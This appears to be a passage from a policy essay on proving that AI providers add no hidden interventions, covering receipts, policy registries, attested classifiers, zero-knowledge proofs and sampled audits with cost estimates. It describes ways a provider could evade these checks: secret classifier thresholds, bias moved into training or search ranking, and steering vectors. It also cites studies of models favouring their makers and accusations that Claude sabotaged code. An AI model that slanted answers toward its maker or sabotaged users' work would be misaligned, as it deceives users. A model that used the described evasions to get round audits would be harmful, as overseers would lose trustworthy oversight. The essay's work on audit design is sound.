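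A provider can also prove that it ran a classifier and leave users to assume that the classifier works. Jin and colleagues, whose Proof-of-Guardrail system shows that an agent's answer went through a public safety filter, measured how well one such filter performed. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, so about four in ten of the texts it flagged were harmless. Its recall was 0.54, the share of unsafe texts that it caught. The F1 score combines the two:

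F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. Most of the test examples were harmless, and the published figures imply that about 81% of the filter's verdicts were right. A developer could truthfully advertise the 81% and attach a valid attestation to every unsafe answer the filter missed. Jin and colleagues call this risk a "misalignment of trust".

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a classifier's blind spots mathematically. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each one converts a text into a long list of numbers, takes a weighted sum and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists, so that each number had a lowest value *l* and a highest value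 *u*. A larger sum always gives a higher score, so they could find the lowest score anywhere in the box by taking the worse end of every range:

*z*<sub>min</sub> = Σ min(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*l*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *b*

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> are the weights and *b* is a constant. If even this sum gave a score above the threshold, the classifier would catch everything in the box. No classifier passed this test. With one box or several, and at both thresholds tried, the researchers found points inside that the classifier would treat as harmless.

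This finding is less serious than it sounds. A box includes a lot of empty space, and nobody can turn a point in it back into words, so some holes may not match anything a person could write. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes also scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so a single box around all of them was bound to contain a hole.

Those missed texts are better evidence than the boxes. In an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic examples and classified 98.5% of all examples correctly, yet it too gave some toxic texts in the larger set scores near zero. The researchers studied only toxicity classifiers they had trained themselves, so their results don't show how often a commercial bioweapons classifier fails. The results do show that a classifier can have serious gaps even if it does well on a test and has a valid proof of execution.

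The threshold matters as much as the classifier. With a threshold of 0.48, the BERT classifier caught 86 of 100 toxic examples, and 93% of the texts it flagged were toxic. With a threshold of 0.13, it caught all 100, but only 63% of the texts it flagged were toxic. A provider could prove that it had run either version. It could also register a secret threshold of 0.99, run the classifier on every request and almost never block anything. It could then prove to regulators that a bioweapons classifier had screened all its traffic.

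### Moving the intervention outside the proof

A provider that has to account for injected text and steering vectors may be able to get the same effect another way, for example through training. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates and a preregistered method. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect was xAI's, at 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

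A user could hardly notice this, because each answer reads like a reasonable opinion and the pattern appears only across many answers. Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar but small effect. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate of the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035 was about 3.2% higher when the question tagged Anthropic than when it tagged another company. Google's Gemini leaned the other way. If such leanings come from training, a receipt would correctly record that the provider had added nothing to the request.

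A provider can also hide an intervention in its search tool. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, said somebody had changed Grok's system prompt to refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A commitment would have recorded that change because it was in the prompt. If a company built a similar rule into its search tool, the unwanted pages would never reach the model, and the prompt would not show the rule.

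The software around the model can also change while the model stays the same. Fortune (2026) reports that developers complained earlier in the year after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways they said made it worse. A provider could also use a second, unlisted model to summarise long files before the main model reads them. If the second model were instructed to leave out criticism of the provider, the main model would answer faithfully from a slanted summary.

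### A misleading answer with valid receipts

Suppose the teacher asks which cabinet to buy for storing nitric acid. Her provider has a deal with a company that sells painted steel cabinets, and the provider's search tool moves pages that criticise the company to the bottom of the results.

1. The tool finds 40 relevant pages, including six from schools whose steel cabinets rusted within a year. It sends the model five other pages.
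2. The provider builds the model's input from its published system prompt, the teacher's question and the five pages. No classifier fires, and the provider adds no reminder.
3. The model recommends the steel cabinet, which is a fair summary of the five pages.
4. The provider returns the answer with a receipt, an attestation and a zero-knowledge proof.

The teacher's software checks all of it.

| What it checks | Result | What she can conclude |
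|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and answer | They match | Nobody altered either on the way |
| Commitment to any intervention | It opens to "none" | The provider added no reminder |
| Policy set | The same as her colleague's | The same registered rules applied to both |
| Attestation | It matches the public code | The server ran that code |
| Proof of the answer | Valid | The committed model wrote this answer from this input |
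| Origin of the five pages | "Search results" | The pages came from the search tool |

Every conclusion in the table is true, yet she buys the cabinet and the acid's fumes corrode it. An auditor who picked this conversation and reran the model would get the same answer, because the missing pages were never part of the model's input. The provider also treats all its users equally, since they all get the same biased ranking.

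The provider could extend the proof to the search tool by registering its ranking rule and committing to the list of 40 pages. A dishonest provider could then still hide the critical pages by leaving them out of the search index. Each extension prevents one way of hiding information, but the proof can't cover everything, and users need to know what it leaves out.

### Independent definitions and whole-system specifications

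An outside panel could define a category before anyone tests the classifier. For "bioweapons", the panel would write a definition, collect borderline examples and have several biologists label them separately. If the biologists agreed on only 95% of the examples, the category would be too loosely defined to support a certificate of 99% accuracy. Once the provider had committed to its classifier, the auditor would have to write new test questions. This would be expensive for bioweapons, because every audit would need experts to write new dangerous questions and keep them from spreading.

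In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The essay concerns the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, which is much harder to measure than whether a reminder entered a model's input. But the objection also applies to a claim like "our classifier enforces our bioweapons policy", which nobody can verify until the policy has an agreed meaning.

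A provider can also move an intervention to another part of the system, because a company can change how its deployed product behaves without changing a document like Claude's constitution. To address this, Forethought suggests that companies either declare that the same rules apply equally to every deployed system or publish a "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves.

A specification of this kind would have to cover the search tool in the cabinet example, so the provider would have to disclose the biased ranking or break its own published rules. The specification would also give auditors a list of components to check. But a provider could write that it ranks pages "by quality" and count criticism of its business partner as low quality, so the specification would need to be detailed enough to test.

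### Pledges and whistleblowers

Forethought also wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers only under certain conditions. One reason is that a company that builds such interventions for its own purposes may come under pressure to use them for someone else's. Governments have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech, and Forethought expects they could do the same with AI companies.

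Forethought's pledge would require companies to disclose conditional interventions prominently, which the passage in Fable 5's system card did not do. When Anthropic made the safeguard described in that passage visible, its statement, reproduced by Willison, told developers, "You will see this every time it happens." That promise covered only requests about frontier LLM development, whereas the pledge would cover every subject.

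The pledge's wording would still leave gaps. The provider in the cabinet example could argue that its ranking rule applies to every search and so is not conditional. The pledge also would not cover a bias from training, because it concerns what a company does while the model is running. It would work better alongside a system specification that covers the search tool and the aims of training.

A pledge also makes it clear to employees when their company has done something wrong. Forethought argues that reporting a hidden intervention should be as reasonable for an employee as reporting a breach of the model's published rules. Employees can see what the proofs leave out. For example, the engineer who maintains the search tool knows how it ranks pages, even if no receipt records the ranking.

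Commitments could make an employee's report easier to believe. If she disclosed a secret prompt and its salt, anyone could check them against the public registry without the provider's help. But the company could fire her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and it would easily identify her if only three people knew about the intervention. She needs legal protection against dismissal and lawsuits, at least when she reports to a regulator or a named auditor. Reporting to either would also keep a legitimate safeguard's wording out of public view.

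Forethought admits that pledges give only "rather weak" protection, and recent experience supports this. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company could at least enter its pledge in the same public log as its policies, so that it couldn't change or withdraw the pledge unnoticed.

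### Deserved trust and false reassurance

How much a valid proof should raise the teacher's trust depends on how easily a dishonest provider could have produced the same proof. Suppose she starts out believing that 90% of providers are honest, and that every honest provider can supply the proof. If 80% of dishonest ones could supply it too, by moving their interventions to a search tool, her confidence should rise only to

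0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 92%

If only 10% of dishonest providers could manage this, her confidence should rise to 99%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the strength of the cryptography alone doesn't determine how confident she should be, since the proof could be equally hard to forge in both cases.

Most users won't make this calculation. They will see a "verified" badge, which could raise their trust by far more than two percentage points. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, since the experiments HassanNejad cites on explanations of AI advice gave mixed results and didn't test proofs about hidden interventions.

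Partial proof is still worth having. Without it, one employee can add a hidden instruction in minutes and remove it the next day. To get the same effect despite the proof, a provider may have to retrain a model or alter a search tool that millions of people use. That usually takes longer and involves more colleagues, any of whom might report it. Auditors also know which parts the proof doesn't cover and can concentrate on those.

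People who see only the badge are most at risk of false reassurance. A provider could reduce that risk by stating the check's limits alongside its claim, in the same size type: "We added no text to your question. This check does not cover how our search tool chose its pages." The second sentence would have given the teacher a reason to look for other reviews before buying the cabinet.

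## What would a complete scheme look like, and what would it cost?

No single mechanism supports all six claims, so a provider would have to combine several. The design below is hypothetical. Its provider answers 10 million requests a day and intervenes in 3,000 of them. That is 0.03%, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's silent safeguard. Each intervention is a reminder like the chemistry teacher's, which the provider injects when a classifier fires. The average conversation has 1,000 tokens.

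### The scheme step by step

1. Before using a reminder, classifier, threshold or routing rule, the provider enters a salted hash of it in the policy registry, and outside witnesses sign the new root.
2. The provider returns a signed receipt with every answer. The receipt contains salted hashes of the request and the answer, the number of the policy set in force, and a commitment to the intervention or to the word "none". It also carries a sealed copy of the opening that only the auditor can decrypt.
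3. At the end of the day, the provider puts the hashes of all 10 million receipts into one hash tree. It publishes the root and sends the hashes to the auditor.
4. When a classifier fires, the user normally sees a coarse category, such as "chemistry", with the answer. For a new safeguard, the provider may hold the label back for a week. After that week it opens the category field of every receipt to its user, including those that contain "none".
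5. The classifier runs in secure hardware, behind a public wrapper that checks it against the registry and signs its verdict.
6. Once the root is public, the provider tells the auditor which 3,000 records contain interventions. She picks 299 of those at random and 9,985 of the others. The provider opens them on isolated computers that neither side controls alone, where an open language model reads the reminders and the provider's model runs again on the recorded input.
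7. A year after retiring a reminder, the provider publishes its text and salt. Retired classifiers stay secret, because they could show an attacker what their successors miss.

The 9,985 openings are about 0.1% of a day's traffic. If the provider had secretly changed another 3,000 answers and every check worked, these openings would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one of the changed answers. The 299 give her the same chance of catching a fault, such as a wrong label, that affects 1% of the declared interventions.

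A tree with 10 million leaves needs 24 levels, since 2<sup>24</sup> is about 16.8 million. To show the teacher that her receipt is in the log, the provider sends her 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. She has to wait until the next day for them, but the provider already committed to logging the receipt when it signed it.

### The daily bill

| Item | Amount per day |
|---|---:|
| Commitments of 32 bytes each | 320 MB |
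| Sealed copies of 2 kilobytes each | 20 GB |
| Conversations kept for the auditor | 40 GB |
| Signing receipts | About 4 hours on one processor core |
| Protecting the classifier with secure hardware | About 1 extra GPU-hour |
| Rerunning 10,284 answers on three computers each | About 0.3% of the day's computing |
| Reading records that the audit flags | About 17 hours of staff time |

Some of these amounts rest on assumptions. We assume that signing takes 1.5 milliseconds per receipt, the slowest median Guan measured for checking one. We also assume that the classifier needs 5 milliseconds of GPU time per request and that the protection slows it by 8%, the worst loss Chrapek and Copik measured. For staff time, we assume that the language model wrongly flags 1% of records and that a person takes ten minutes to read each flagged record.

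On these figures, computing costs little and labor is the largest regular expense. The provider would also have to build the system. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes simpler receipts that record which model and service handled a request, and lists the work they would require: data formats, logging, access control, retention rules, interface design and customer support.

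The auditor doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs, because she can rerun the model, but they would let people who don't trust her check the same answers. *FlashProve-Next* reports 450 GPU-seconds for one short reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 9,985 replies would take about 52 GPU-days, or 52 GPUs running for a whole day. At roughly $2.50 an hour, the price implied by Solberg's figures for Sable, that would cost about $3,100 a day, or 0.03 cents for each of the 10 million requests. Preparation raises the total to 66 GPU-days.

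This figure can't simply be scaled up to a frontier model. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and their conversations are often much longer. Even the small model's proof needed about 100 GiB of ordinary memory and 55 GiB of GPU memory. But the system checks only a sample of the calculations, so its work doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size. The paper estimates that for a 70-billion-parameter model, the part of the proof checking the committed weights would be only about four times as large.

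Systems that prove something different give very different totals. At the 111 tokens a second that FlashProve reached on its 400-billion-parameter model, proving 9,985 conversations of 1,000 tokens would take about one GPU-day, but the proofs wouldn't cover a hidden prompt. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. At that rate, the same conversations would take about two GPU-days. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable had published nothing outsiders could use to rerun the test and hadn't named its proof system.

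The provider would also need a record of the model's internal calculations for each answer it proves. *FlashProve-Next* captures 0.82 megabytes per token for its small model. At that rate, storing records for every answer until the auditor chose which ones needed proofs would take about 8.2 petabytes a day. The provider could instead recompute the records for the chosen answers, which the paper's definition of a valid proof allows.

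### Two requests

Suppose the teacher asks about nitric acid and a colleague asks the same chatbot for a quiz on the periodic table. The chemistry classifier flags the first request but not the second.

| Who is looking | The teacher's request | The colleague's request |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A guarded answer, the label "chemistry" and a receipt | An ordinary answer and a receipt of the same length |
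| An attacker with a copy of the receipt | A commitment that could contain anything | A commitment that looks no different |
| The auditor, if she picks the record | The reminder, the classifier's verdict and the result of the rerun | The word "none" and the result of the rerun |

A week later, the provider opens the colleague's category field, and he sees that the entry is "none". Schmalbach argues that such entries are useful because people investigating a bad answer need to know what didn't happen. If "none" is false, the colleague has a signed false statement. The teacher can read the reminder itself a year after the provider retires it. If she complains sooner, the auditor can open her sealed copy and tell her whether the reminder matched the registered policy.

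An attacker can send requests and see the label on each one the classifier flags, so the provider still has to limit repeated attempts.

### A provider that cheats

Now suppose the provider faces a lawsuit over its data centre's water use and wants to give vague answers to people who ask about it. These people send 3,000 requests a day.

The provider could inject an unregistered text and record it truthfully. The auditor would catch this in step 6 on the first day, because half of the declared interventions she opened would match no registry entry. Registering the text as a chemistry reminder wouldn't help, since a check by the language model or a human reader would show that it has nothing to do with chemistry. Users who asked about a lawsuit and got the label "chemistry" would probably also complain.

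The provider could inject the text and record "none". Rerunning the model without the text would usually give a different answer, so with 9,985 openings the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching the provider on the first day. A mild steering vector is harder to detect. If reruns expose only one steered answer in 20, the auditor would need about 20 days to reach the same 95% chance.

If the provider left these conversations out of the log, step 3 would detect the omission, except in the provider's own app, which might never run the check. Even if only 1% of users asked for an inclusion proof, about 30 of the 3,000 would find their receipts missing.

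A provider is less likely to be caught if it steers fewer answers. Suppose it steers only the answers to one journalist, who sends 20 requests a day. Each day, the auditor has about a 2% chance of opening one of those requests. If every check works, she is more likely than not to find a steered answer within 35 days. If only one check in 20 works, her chance of finding one over a whole year is about 31%.

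If the provider owns the servers and has the skill, it could also forge the wrapper's attestation, and step 5 would then fail. The auditor could still run the registered classifier on the sampled requests, on a computer the provider has never handled, and check whether the verdicts match.

No step detects a provider that trains the model to be vague about water or removes critical pages from its search index, because the provider could truthfully report "none".

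### Receipts that already exist

Phala, a company that sells access to open-weight models in secure hardware, already issues a signed receipt for every response. According to Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, the receipt contains hashes of the request as Phala's gateway received it and as the gateway sent it on, and hashes of the response before and after the gateway processed it. A customer can therefore see whether the gateway changed either one, though a change may only be to the formatting. The documented fields don't include a commitment to added text that Phala could open later. If the model's host fails an attestation check, Phala doesn't forward the request.

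Phala's *Private Inference* shows the same receipt format working across several other hosts, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Fortanix. It reports daily traffic of 648,000 tokens through the gateway OpenRouter on 11 November 2026. If a conversation uses 1,000 tokens, that is about 650 conversations, compared with 10 million in the illustration.

Even these receipts depend on details that few customers would check. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* found that Phala's models on the RedPill service started from software that let the operator log in remotely. The attestation was accurate, because it covered that software, but no check by the customer could remove the operator's access.

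The large providers offer only parts of a receipt. OpenAI's API reports whether a request received the priority service the customer paid for. On 29 April 2026, Schmalbach compared the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found none with a portable record of how it had handled an individual answer. Schmalbach wants every withheld field marked as redacted, with a reason. In the scheme above, that mark would have to appear on every receipt, whether or not the provider had altered the answer.

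Engineers have also begun proposing standards. Three Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that may or may not become internet standards, cover parts of the design:

- Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, has the provider log each request before any safety check and then log exactly one outcome, which is a refusal, an answer or an error. An auditor can compare the totals. A silently weakened answer would count as an ordinary answer, and a request that the provider never logged would leave no trace.
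- Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, defines a receipt signed inside secure hardware, with hashes of the model, the request and the response. It covers the main processor's attestation but not the GPU's. Software that follows the draft must reject unknown fields, so a provider couldn't add a commitment to a reminder without a new version of the format.
- Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, specifies a small receipt that ties a decision to the hash of a request. This fits the trigger claim, but the receipt proves only what the signer said it decided.

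Kamimura's rule would be a useful addition to the illustration because it would make it harder for the provider to wait for the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to log a request. It would require a second entry for each request, or another 320 MB a day. Kamimura reports no known outside implementations. The draft forbids storing the original prompt, which protects privacy but prevents an auditor from rerunning it.

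### The mechanisms compared

In the table, "partly" means the mechanism covers some cases or some parts of the system, and "sampled" means it gives statistical evidence.

| Mechanism | Identity | Execution | Trigger | Property | Equal treatment | Absence | Who or what users must trust | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | No | No | Stated, not proved | No | No | No | The provider | Almost none | In use for refusals |
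| Receipt with a commitment | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | The provider's record | A few kilobytes per answer | Prototypes, and similar receipts at Phala |
| Policy registry | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | The witnesses | Small | In use for certificates and Apple's software |
| Attested wrapper | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | The chipmaker and whoever holds the servers | A few percent of computing | Hardware available, wrapper not built |
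| Zero-knowledge proof of the classifier | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | The proof system | An estimated 0.6 to 7 GPU-seconds | Not built |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the answer | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | The proof system | 450 GPU-seconds for a very small model | Research software |
| Sampled audit | Yes | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled | The auditor | About 0.3% of computing, plus staff | Parts tested, no full system |

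Identity is the easiest claim to support, and no mechanism fully proves absence.

### What to adopt first

A provider could begin with labels and a registry, which need no new hardware or changes to the model. Anthropic already labels refusals and publishes the names of its reminders, so it could also label the reminders and register a hash of each. Receipts should come next, because they tie a registered reminder to the teacher's conversation. They should cover untouched answers from the start.

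Sampled audits need a contract as well as software. The six companies that have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December could include receipt sampling in those contracts, though the accord doesn't require it. The attested wrapper can follow once receipts are working.

The first proof to build is the classifier's. Even at 7 seconds per proof, proving the verdicts on all 3,000 requests flagged each day would take about six GPU-hours. Proofs of whole answers can wait until they work for large models and small interventions.

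### Who gains and who loses

An honest provider gains evidence it can use in disputes. For example, developers accused Claude in November of sabotaging their code. With such a scheme, Anthropic could have opened the accusers' receipts and let an auditor rerun the conversations, which would have narrowed the argument to what happened in training.

The same records can hurt the provider, because a court can order it to open them and they make every mistaken intervention easy to prove. Going first is also a disadvantage, because a company that shows users 3,000 labelled interventions a day may look more intrusive than a rival that makes 30,000 and labels none. A shared standard or a law would remove this disadvantage, and so might a backlash against the rival like the one Anthropic faced in June.

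Honest resellers could show that they pass requests on unchanged, which would set them apart from the unofficial services that fail identity checks. They would also lose some secrecy, because a receipt signed by the original provider reveals who supplied the answer. Schmalbach would hide the chain of suppliers from ordinary users and show it to administrators and auditors. Resellers that secretly substitute cheaper models would lose the most, so they have an incentive to remove receipts, but this works only if their customers accept answers without receipts.

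Customers gain most when something goes wrong. Schmalbach describes a fictional company, Northstar, whose contract-summary tool leaves out an important exception. Its engineers can't tell at first whether the cause is the prompt, the document search, a fallback to a weaker model or a change of model version. The receipt rules out a fallback and shows that the model's name now points to a newer version than the one they tested. The teacher would get similar help in understanding her guarded answer, because she would know that a reminder had affected it.

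In return, customers give up some privacy, because the provider has to keep conversations that the auditor might open. A law firm whose contract forbids the provider from storing its conversations could keep them itself and supply one if the auditor picked it. The provider would then keep only the hidden text and the salts. Business customers also have the most power to get providers to issue receipts. They can require receipts in their contracts and set their software to reject any answer without one, whereas someone using a free app has to accept whatever the app shows.
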